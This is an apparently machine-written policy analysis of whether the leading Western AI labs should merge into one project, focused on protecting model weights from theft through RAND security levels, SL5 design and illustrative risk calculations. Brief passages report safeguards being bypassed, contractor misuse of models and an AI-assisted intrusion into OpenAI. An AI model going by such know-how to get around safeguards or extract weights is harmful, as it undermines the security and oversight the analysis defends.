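# Should the Western frontier AI labs be merged into one project? How to judge the security case

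## The labs, the merger proposal and the terms needed to judge it

A handful of companies, most of them American, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Since 2024 some analysts and officials have proposed or predicted a *single project* in place of that competition, meaning that only one organization in the United States and allied countries would be allowed to train the most capable models. Creating one would require a *merger* of the existing companies, or at least of the parts that train their largest models, regardless of who owned the merged organization.

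The main argument for a merger is security. Supporters argue that one organization could protect its models better than several can, and that it could be more careful with no rival at home. Opponents argue that a merger would concentrate power dangerously, and some doubt that it would improve security.

Both sides are thinking of models more capable than those now on sale. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known forecast of a merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

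### Three labs in front

A *frontier lab* is a company able to train the most capable models of the day. In late 2026 the three leading labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reviewed the firm's ranking in early December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62.

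The lead among the top labs changes quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. A day later Google took the lead with 59 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks after that, Google released a slightly better model, its fourth in seven weeks, but it ranked only third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A merger would therefore join near equals, with no obvious candidate to absorb the other two.

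It is less clear which labs count as frontier labs. Artificial Analysis found that Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 both scored above Google's best model on one test of office work in October. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). So a merger of the top three would leave other American companies perhaps half a year behind, and a single project in the strict sense would have to bar them from catching up.

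The US government owns none of the three labs. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. It is based in London, which is one reason people speak of a Western project and not just an American one. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and Microsoft holds a large stake in it. Anthropic's investors include Amazon and Google, so Google already owns part of a competitor. Government ownership is no longer a fringe idea, though. President Trump showed interest in government stakes in the leading labs in early June 2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, and his administration had already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

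### The lead over China

The *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. DeepSeek acknowledges a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. EconoTimes reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took only 93 days to match one earlier American model, but Kimi was still 11 or 12 points below the leaders on the main index.

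The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends a good deal on the test. Artificial Analysis reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one. Tests with private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train on, make up 60 percent of the new version's weight. Kimi did worst on the hard scientific tasks, solving 34 percent, compared with 63 percent for the best American model. By early December, after the American labs' November releases, the gap on the whole index had grown to 18 points. The gap is also wide in hacking ability, which bears most directly on security. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the older Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a British and American test from July, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent.

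The lag may now be growing. Chinese developers have relied in part on *distillation*, or training a model on a more capable model's answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it. Since November 19, a US rule has also required licenses for Chinese companies to use large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely.

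Seven or eight months is therefore a fair working estimate of the gap in general ability, though it is probably too low for hacking and the hardest science. The estimate also covers only released models. Anthropic has kept its most capable model, Mythos, from the general public, and nobody outside the labs can say how far ahead their internal models are or what the Chinese labs are holding back.

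### What a thief would get

Theft could wipe out a lead of that size in a day, because a model is a very long list of numbers, the *model weights*, which can be copied. At the start of training, the numbers are random and the model produces gibberish. A program then gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. This process is repeated over trillions of words and is called *pre-training*, the first and largest stage. In shorter stages afterward, the lab adapts the model to particular uses, such as writing software, and trains it to refuse dangerous requests.

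Pre-training takes most of the *compute*, the chips and computing time that go into a model. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that training xAI's Grok 3, the largest run they knew of in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶. If chips deliver 40 percent of their rated speed during training, as they assume, Grok 3 would have taken roughly 120,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days to train.

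Training produces a file of weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Moonshot posted them online on November 4, and since then anyone with the hardware has been able to run the model without Moonshot's help or permission. A thief who copied the weights of Claude or GPT could do the same. The copy would work exactly as the original does, the lab couldn't monitor it or switch it off, and a little further training could remove its refusals. That is why Situational Awareness describes the weights of a future system as "literally a copy of superintelligence".

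Stolen weights are of limited use. Running a large model for many users takes a great many chips, so a state with data centers gains more from a theft than a criminal gang does. The stolen model also becomes outdated, and the thief would need the lab's code and research secrets to build the next one. Distillation bypasses the security around the weights because it needs only a customer's access to the model's answers, but it produces an imitation rather than a copy.

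How much a theft would matter today is debatable. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. By that measure, a thief who stole the best closed model would gain about four months over what he could download for free. The security case for a merger therefore relies on the gap growing or on future models, for which a few months might matter much more.

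### The argument, step by step

The argument for a merger is that advanced AI can do catastrophic harm and that nobody can rely on several competing labs to all guard it well and develop it slowly, so a single project should hold it.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise mostly with predictions. He argues that superintelligence would yield new weapons and would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so that a lead of months could decide a war. Some more modest evidence appeared in 2026, when Anthropic judged Mythos so good at finding software flaws that it gave the model only to selected companies and organizations that look after critical systems. The Cairo Review argues that a lab which does this has already conceded the central premise behind state control. Such a lab has conceded that some models need guarding, but that does not settle how many organizations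 may hold them.

The second premise combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. One is about theft. Situational Awareness argues that a private company probably could not protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. The company would need extreme vetting of staff, work in sealed facilities and physical protection of its data centers, much of which only a government can supply. The other claim is about haste. A lab that sees an ambiguous warning sign might want to delay its next training run by three months, but it may not do so because its competitors could go ahead. Aschenbrenner wants the West to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which requires coordination among the labs. He considers ordinary regulation too slow when the situation changes every week.

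Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if the single holder can do what several could not and people can trust it with the result. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would be competent, only that the alternative is worse. He argues that it could be trusted because courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for a very long time, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested" (presumably a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023). In a footnote, he compares moving to a government project with the civilizational achievement of giving governments the biggest guns, which replaced "medieval-like fights of all against all" with courts.

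The merger proposal is weakest on why there should be only one project. A government that can vet staff and protect data centers at one company could presumably do so at three. Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command supports public authority over the labs, which doesn't require a single lab. The case for a merger also needs a reason why the government could protect or restrain one lab but not several.

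### From forecast to accord

The idea moved from an essay into official documents within months, and relations between Washington and the labs have changed considerably since.

- In June 2024 Aschenbrenner forecast in Situational Awareness that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge into it.
- In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, as Berg and Ho recount.
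- In December 2024 the research group Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), whose tentative answer was that centralizing is "probably net bad".
- In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.
- In September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

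Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, but so far the government has increased its control over the labs without merging them. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day procedure for labs to show the government their models before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review treats this as *soft nationalization*, in which the government gains control through many separate measures without taking ownership. It expects reporting duties first, then conditions on training and release, then classified work inside the labs. It considers outright seizure a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis strikes.

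This changes what a merger should be compared with. In 2024 it could be compared with unregulated startups. By late 2026 the realistic alternative is several labs under increasing government control, so a proposal that still uses the 2024 comparison overstates the benefits of a single project.

Anyone advising on a merger needs answers to the following questions, roughly in this order, because the early answers limit the later ones.

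1. What exactly would the merger combine: whole companies, or only their pre-training?
2. Would one project keep model weights safer from theft than several labs can?
3. Would it end the race among Western labs?
4. Would pooling their compute lengthen the lead over China, once China had responded?
5. Is one safety standard worth more than several independent teams that can find each other's mistakes?
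6. How much extra concentration of power is a slower race worth?
7. What does the atomic bomb program show about a single state project?
8. How did earlier mergers of railroads, arms makers and rocket builders turn out?
9. What would the transition cost in law, staff, money and time?
10. Which checks could the founders of a single project build into it, and would those still hold once it was powerful?
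11. Could common rules for several labs bring the same gains?
12. Does the security case for a merger survive the answers?

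## Deciding what exactly would be merged

"One project" can mean a government laboratory that takes over the labs' staff and models, or a shared data center where separate companies train a single model together. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and run jointly. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* lists nine things that the phrase leaves open, from the project's goals to how it would sell what it develops.

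Five choices matter most for judging a merger:

- What would the labs pool: compute, pre-training, or all their research and products?
- Who would own the project?
- Who would control it, in the sense of being able to order a training run or stop one?
- Which countries would belong?
- What could companies still do outside it?

The owner of an asset often doesn't control it. Shareholders own a defense contractor's factory, but the government largely decides what the factory makes and who may buy it. The choice of what companies may still do outside the project gets the least attention and may matter most, because if they can keep training frontier models there, the project is just one more competitor.

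### What counts as centralized

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's 2024 analysis of a merger, considers development centralized when only one project does pre-training. By this narrow definition, development isn't centralized if two organizations are allowed to pre-train frontier models, however strict the rules are.

Licensing therefore doesn't qualify as a merger. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) treats regulation and a joint project as separate institutions. Under the regulation he proposes, a company would send the government a risk assessment before a large training run. Later, a regulator might have to approve the run, inspect the data center and authorize the model's release. Three companies that passed every check would still train three models and hold three sets of weights. Common standards don't qualify either. OpenAI's statement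 *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) proposes shared safety standards but also defends competition, on the grounds that it helps prevent a concentration of power.

Davidson prefers the narrow definition because it tracks power. A regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it has no model of its own to use against anyone. An organization that alone does pre-training has the best model in the West, and everyone else depends on it for theirs. (An agency that licensed only one applicant would create a single project by another route, so the number of licenses is what counts.)

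The definition leaves the later stages of training open. One project could do all the pre-training and pass the weights to several companies, which would adapt them into competing products.

### The proposals compared

The most official proposal is the Manhattan-style program that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for the firm Gladstone AI, examines how such a project could work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed an international version in January 2026. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his remarks from Robert Wright's newsletter. In the table, "Open" means that the proposal doesn't settle that choice.

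| Proposal | What the labs would pool | Owner | Final say | Members | Allowed outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission | Open | Open | US government | United States | Open |
| Harris and Harris | Investment and a new data center; the rest open | Public-private partnership | US government supervises | United States | Open |
| Belfield | Money and chips, later all frontier training | Public-private partnership | US government, after consulting the others | United States and democratic allies | Smaller models; adapting the project's models |
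| Brundage | Security work, then safety research, then frontier training | Open | Spread among governments, companies and the public | US and allies first, eventually all countries | Smaller models |
| Hassabis | The final steps to AGI | Open | Open | The whole world | Open |

The commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project does little to specify what would be merged. Congress could give enormous sums to three competing labs and call that a Manhattan Project without merging them. Brundage notes that "Manhattan Project for AI" has no agreed definition. The phrase suggests national aims and military uses, but few of the people who use it seem to want the original project's secrecy, and they may not want its way of making decisions either. Belfield notes that the US government hid a significant part of the project's funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and that Britain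 and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no say.

Harris and Harris spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. They don't choose between nationalizing the labs, putting them on contract and influencing them with money and infrastructure, but their report suggests a rough design. The project would be a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear nonproliferation. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run the project day to day, so officials would supervise it, with close attention to security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would pay to make the models more capable, in return for profits from whatever the project could safely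 sell. The government would pay for the security, control research and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

Harris and Harris mention a merger of the labs in a footnote about dividing the revenue. Their firmest demands are for a new data center, far from cities and secure by design, and for an intelligence operation that actively disrupts rival projects. In early 2025, several teams were studying whether existing data centers could be made as secure, and had tentatively concluded that they could not. That is a good argument for new buildings, but three labs could share them without merging. Harris and Harris also want much better security at the existing labs even if Washington never starts a national project. Outsiders can't check their most alarming findings, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and long passages are blacked out.

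### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield gives the fullest design, which has five phases. He models it on the F-35 fighter program, in which one American contractor leads, allies share the cost, and a country's contribution affects how early it gets access. Members would include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada, several of which hold parts of the chip supply chain that the United States needs. Formal voting could end in deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects Washington to decide after consulting the other members, who could always withdraw.

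1. The members agree on a pilot and commit to buy the next generation of AI chips.
2. They build a data center with those chips and train one frontier model under strict security and testing.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat it on a larger scale, with a new decision every one to two years.
4. The project absorbs the remaining private and national efforts. The law doesn't ban private training, but chipmakers sell their best chips first to the project, perhaps only to the project, and companies get them a generation later.
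5. The project shares information with rivals such as China, and might admit inspectors, to reassure them.

Until the project absorbs the other efforts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would go on training their own models. This could easily last three years or more, because the pace depends on chip generations. During that time, the project wouldn't end the race or reduce the number of labs to guard. Google also designs its own AI chips, so absorbing it would require a rule that binds the factories that make them, not just chip sellers.

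Belfield also ranks corporate, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an adversarial race, but last on feasibility. Corporate projects come first only on feasibility, because they already exist. On security, the main argument for a merger, the national project comes first and the allied one second. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements, and he offers them as a contribution to a debate. They also leave out the option of several companies under strict rules, although Belfield recommends such rules in the same paper, so they can help someone choose among kinds of project but can't show that a merger is better than regulation.

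### The two versions of a CERN for AI

Brundage cares most about the order of events. Companies and countries would first work together on secure chips and data centers, then on safety research and a common plan for building more capable models. They would combine compute, engineers and research secrets only after that, to take AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would spread weaker versions of it around the world. Security comes first because, without it, thieves would probably get whatever the members developed. Membership could grow in small steps so that nobody has to take a large risk at once. For example, one company could commit 1 percent of its compute, a second could match it, and the first could then go to 3 percent.

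He wants to centralize the machines but involve many people in the decisions. Governments and the public would help set rules for the AI's behavior and decide how much risk is acceptable, and randomly chosen people might make some decisions. The project would be civilian, though he is unsure what to do about military uses. He hopes every country, including China, will eventually join, in which case it would no longer be a Western project.

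Much of this plan needs no merger. The labs would still be separate during the work on security and safety. In one of the safety measures, each company's experts try to break the other companies' models, which requires separate companies. Brundage suggests a joint venture in which companies share government-provided power and physical security but keep their own chips. Under Davidson's definition, that venture would not be centralized.

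Hassabis proposed a broader membership but gave fewer details. At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big companies were willing. He said "I think so" and described an "international CERN equivalent for AI", in which the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together, with help from philosophers, economists and others. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. His remarks therefore give little support to merging only the Western labs. Wright called Hassabis's answer easy to give, since nobody expects all the competitors to agree soon.

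### The voluntary route in OpenAI's charter

A merger might not need a government to start it. In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

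The Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is safe enough or close enough, so in practice OpenAI would decide. That decision would be hard while the leading labs are nearly level. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over compute. The promise also binds only OpenAI, so if it joined forces with Anthropic, Google would still be competing.

The clause probably no longer shapes OpenAI's plans, so an adviser should give it almost no weight. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in late June 2026. But it had published *Our principles* in April, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the new document leaves out the promise to step aside for a rival. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that five new principles guide its work.

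### Claiming one design's benefits for another

Arguments for a merger usually go wrong by crediting one design with the benefits of several. A proposal might promise the security of a national project and the legitimacy of an allied one, then cite a small pilot as proof that the whole plan is feasible. These benefits conflict. Belfield notes that many government sites admit only citizens as employees, which is hard to combine with a staff from eight countries. And a pilot is feasible largely because it leaves the existing labs alone.

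Whether a merged project would reassure China also depends on its design. Brundage's project might, because China could join it. Belfield would keep China out because of espionage, and would offer it information and perhaps inspections instead. An American project with neither Chinese members nor inspectors would provide neither kind of reassurance. Opponents also confuse different designs when they cite the dangers of a secret military program against a public partnership that its members can leave.

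One remedy is to ask what a design must contain before it can deliver each benefit.

| Claimed benefit | What the design must contain |
|---|---|
| An end to the race among Western labs | A bar on frontier training outside the project |
| A longer lead over China | Compute that the labs actually combine, beyond shared buildings or standards |
| Legitimacy among allies | Allied governments with real influence over decisions |
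| Safer model weights | Protection that separate labs couldn't get, and few copies of the weights |

The number of copies of the model's weights is easy to overlook. Belfield considers two ways for member countries to use a finished model. Their citizens could send requests to the project's own data center, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed organizations in each country. Transfers would give users faster answers, but each one would create another copy to guard, so a project with eight members could end up with more places where weights could be stolen than the three labs have today.

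## Would one project keep model weights safer from theft?

### Who would steal a model, and how

Hobbyists, criminal gangs, unhappy employees and foreign intelligence services might all want a frontier model, and defenses that stop a hobbyist may do nothing against an intelligence service. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and the labs for *Securing AI Model Weights*, now a common standard in the field. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, and attackers have already used the great majority of them on other targets.

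Most of these routes involve intrusion, insiders or suppliers. In an intrusion, someone gets into the lab's computers from outside, through a software flaw or with a stolen password. The flaw can be outside the lab's own systems. The attack on LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

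Insiders have access to the weights, and may copy them for money, under threat or out of conviction. A foreign intelligence service can also send its own people to apply for jobs. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design.

Suppliers are harder for a lab to watch. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used several models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but nobody took any weights. The loss was much smaller than a theft of weights would have been, because Anthropic could cut off the access, and did so within 90 minutes of finding out.

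Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. It also noted that most state-backed intruders go undetected for years, so the small number of known thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each *security level* (SL) by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

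| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor logins, a cloud provider's guarded data centers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defense |
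| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Even SL5 would not guarantee full protection, since RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community.

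The specialists agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, neither a merger nor any other measure will keep the weights from a state that makes stealing them a top priority. The specialists also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

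Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a lab has excellent software defenses but has forgotten a second copy of its weights on a poorly guarded server, the weights are still easy to steal.

### Where the labs stand in late 2026

The labs don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4. On December 4, 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the models that labs use internally, also places frontier companies broadly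 at SL3. If these estimates are right, the labs have gained at most one level in a year and a half.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But according to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its present safeguards aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who exploit newly discovered software flaws. According to the same report, no other frontier developer is good enough at stopping them either. The dispute is therefore about whether the labs have quite reached SL3, and nobody claims that they can keep out a determined Chinese operation today.

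### The work toward SL5

Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. About 100 security engineers and specialists from the labs, government and data center companies work on the technical side. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, published in March 2026. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

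Their design puts a lab's research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the machines that handle the weights sit in a smaller enclosure, which must fit inside a single facility. The enclosure runs only code that the lab has tested and signed, and the link out of it is physically too slow to carry a whole model in a reasonable time. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need 32 days to send out a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Only the most thoroughly vetted people may enter unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

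Two of the draft's open questions bear on a merger. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. The second is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between data centers against a state. If no one can, the enclosures would have to exchange large files on encrypted disks, and training one model across distant sites might become impossible. That would be a problem for a merger meant to pool the labs' scattered chips.

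A third limitation is that, according to RAND, models in public use can't yet meet SL5 because they need a connection to their customers. The task force's design covers training and internal use. A single project that sold its best model would therefore have to run copies of it under weaker protection, as the labs do now.

Work toward SL5 is moving, though perhaps too slowly. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs, according to MATS, an AI safety research program. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 faster. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that on the present path AI will automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. Competing labs are already cooperating on this work. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head both contributed to the draft standard.

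### What one project would gain

An *attack surface* is all the people, systems and places through which an attacker could get in. Forethought accepts that a merger would shrink part of it. Three labs have three login systems, three sets of suppliers and three collections of outside software to check, while a merged project could use one of each. The most demanding parts of SL5, such as special buildings and a vetting program, also have large fixed costs. A merged project would pay these only once and have more money to do so than any single lab.

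A merged project could also hire the best people from each lab's security team. SL4 and SL5 call for staff who have dealt with state attackers, and presumably few people have that experience.

Counterintelligence is harder to buy. The labs are trying, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. A former officer knows how foreign services approach their targets, but no longer sees current intelligence and can't tap a suspect's phone. A project closely tied to the government could call on people who can do both.

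Some critics of Forethought's analysis don't believe that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because a thief will target whichever lab is easiest to steal from. This is probably the best security argument for a merger, since good security at Google does nothing to protect a similar model at a careless competitor. Each additional lab also adds people who know how to build the model and might reveal what they know.

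### Why the gain might not appear

Forethought first replies that some of the attack surface grows with size, since a larger project has more employees who could be bribed and more buildings that could be broken into. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the analysis, answered doubts about this point with a toy example. Suppose three labs have 100 employees each and would stay that size if left separate. The government instead merges them to beat China and funds the project so heavily that it grows to 1,000 people. Thieves then have more than three times as many people to approach.

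Her example works only if the merger causes the growth. A merger that kept the same 300 people and removed the duplicate systems would have a smaller attack surface than the three separate labs. An adviser can check whether the project would grow by asking for the planned headcount and number of sites. The example also doesn't address the weakest-link objection, which Forethought answers by arguing that the government could impose strong security on every lab.

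A project's size matters even more for protecting ideas than for protecting weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) looks at the research techniques that improve models, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A spy in a merged project might learn the best methods of all three labs, while a spy at one lab today learns only that lab's methods. Managers could limit this by telling each team only what it needs to know, but Thiergart thinks the strict compartments typical of secret government programs would reduce the labs' productivity too much.

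A single project would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects it might provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before the defenses were ready. One critic replied that an early thief would get a weaker model, which might do little harm. Hadshar accepted this point but wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

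Government involvement doesn't guarantee security either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

Forethought's last reply is that the state could secure several labs, either by protecting them itself or by setting a high standard that the companies would have strong commercial reasons to meet. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but admits that its researchers aren't security experts. Thiergart's account suggests that the practical obstacles have little to do with the number of labs. She says US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers would move to a remote site. A merged project would employ largely the same people, so it would face the same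 problems.

The remaining argument for a merger is that one SL5 program would cost less and need fewer specialists than three. If there are too few specialists for three programs, a merger has an advantage, at least once it gets through the risky months of moving everything into one organization. The argument is weak if the limit is money, because these companies can afford three programs.

### A worked example

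The following numbers are invented, and only the relations between them matter. Suppose four frontier labs each have a 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen in any year, and the four risks are independent. The chance that all four get through the year without a theft is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, which leaves about a 34 percent chance of at least one theft.

Whether a single project would be safer than four separate labs depends on how much a theft from a lesser lab matters. If every theft is equally bad, the single project is safer as long as its own chance of theft is below 34 percent, more than three times each lab's 10 percent. If only the leader's weights matter, the project's chance of theft must be below the leader's 10 percent, and merging in the other three labs does not reduce the risk.

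The leading labs' models are currently so close in capability that a thief would be satisfied with any of them, which favors the higher threshold. The lower threshold would apply if one lab pulled far ahead, for example by automating its own research first.

The 34 percent figure also assumes that thefts from different labs are independent, which favors the merger. The labs share some chips, cloud services and software, and RAND notes that states reuse a valuable software flaw in many operations. Suppose half of each lab's risk comes from a shared flaw that would expose all four at once. The chance of at least one theft falls to 23 percent. If thieves always succeed against all four or none, it falls to 10 percent, and the two thresholds become the same. A year with a theft would then be worse, since all four models would be stolen. But a single project would have to be safer than a typical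 lab to reduce the number of years with a theft.

A more determined attacker would raise the merged project's risk. Suppose each lab's 10 percent risk comes from one serious attempt per year, and the merged project defends twice as well, so each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. If the attacker makes one attempt a year, the risk is 5 percent. An attacker who would have tried four labs once each can instead try the project four times, which brings the risk to 19 percent. If the merger makes the attacker twice as determined, and it tries eight times, the risk is back at 34 percent.

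| Illustrative case | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Four labs at 10%, independent | 34% |
| Four labs at 10%, half of the risk shared | 23% |
| Four labs at 10%, all of the risk shared | 10% |
| Three labs at 5% and a careless one at 25% | 36% |
| Four labs at 5% | 19% |
| Single project, 5% per attempt, one attempt | 5% |
| Single project, 5% per attempt, four attempts | 19% |
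| Single project, 5% per attempt, eight attempts | 34% |

The case with the careless lab quantifies the weakest-link objection. That lab accounts for most of the risk, and a rule that brought it up to the standard of the other three would cut the total risk from 36 to 19 percent. A single project that faces four attempts has the same 19 percent risk. Merging equally well-defended labs therefore brings no gain by this measure if the attacker redirects all its effort to the merged project. The merger helps only if the project can be defended better than each lab could be on its own, or if the attacker doesn't redirect all its effort.

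The risk also accumulates over time. If each lab has a 10 percent chance of theft per year, four labs have only a 28 percent chance of getting through three years without a theft. A single project with the same annual risk has a 73 percent chance, but the remaining 27 percent risk is still too high for something that supporters of a merger compare to nuclear weapons.

### Keeping weights from small groups and from China

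A merger might protect weights better against small groups than against China. Forethought reasons that making theft harder deters most actors, but that China will be among the last to give up because it is among the most capable and has the strongest motive. One critic objected that theft would become harder for everyone, so China should also be less inclined to try. Hadshar agreed that this holds if nothing else changes. But the same increase in difficulty deters a skilled attacker less, and a merger could make China more afraid of losing the race and more willing to steal. In the worked example, a criminal gang would try once and move on to something easier, while a Chinese intelligence service might try eight times.

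The number of small groups that could attempt a theft is growing because AI does more of the skilled work. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of hacking ability, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who work faster and with fewer resources because of AI. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian company, used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), but a criminal group could do similar work.

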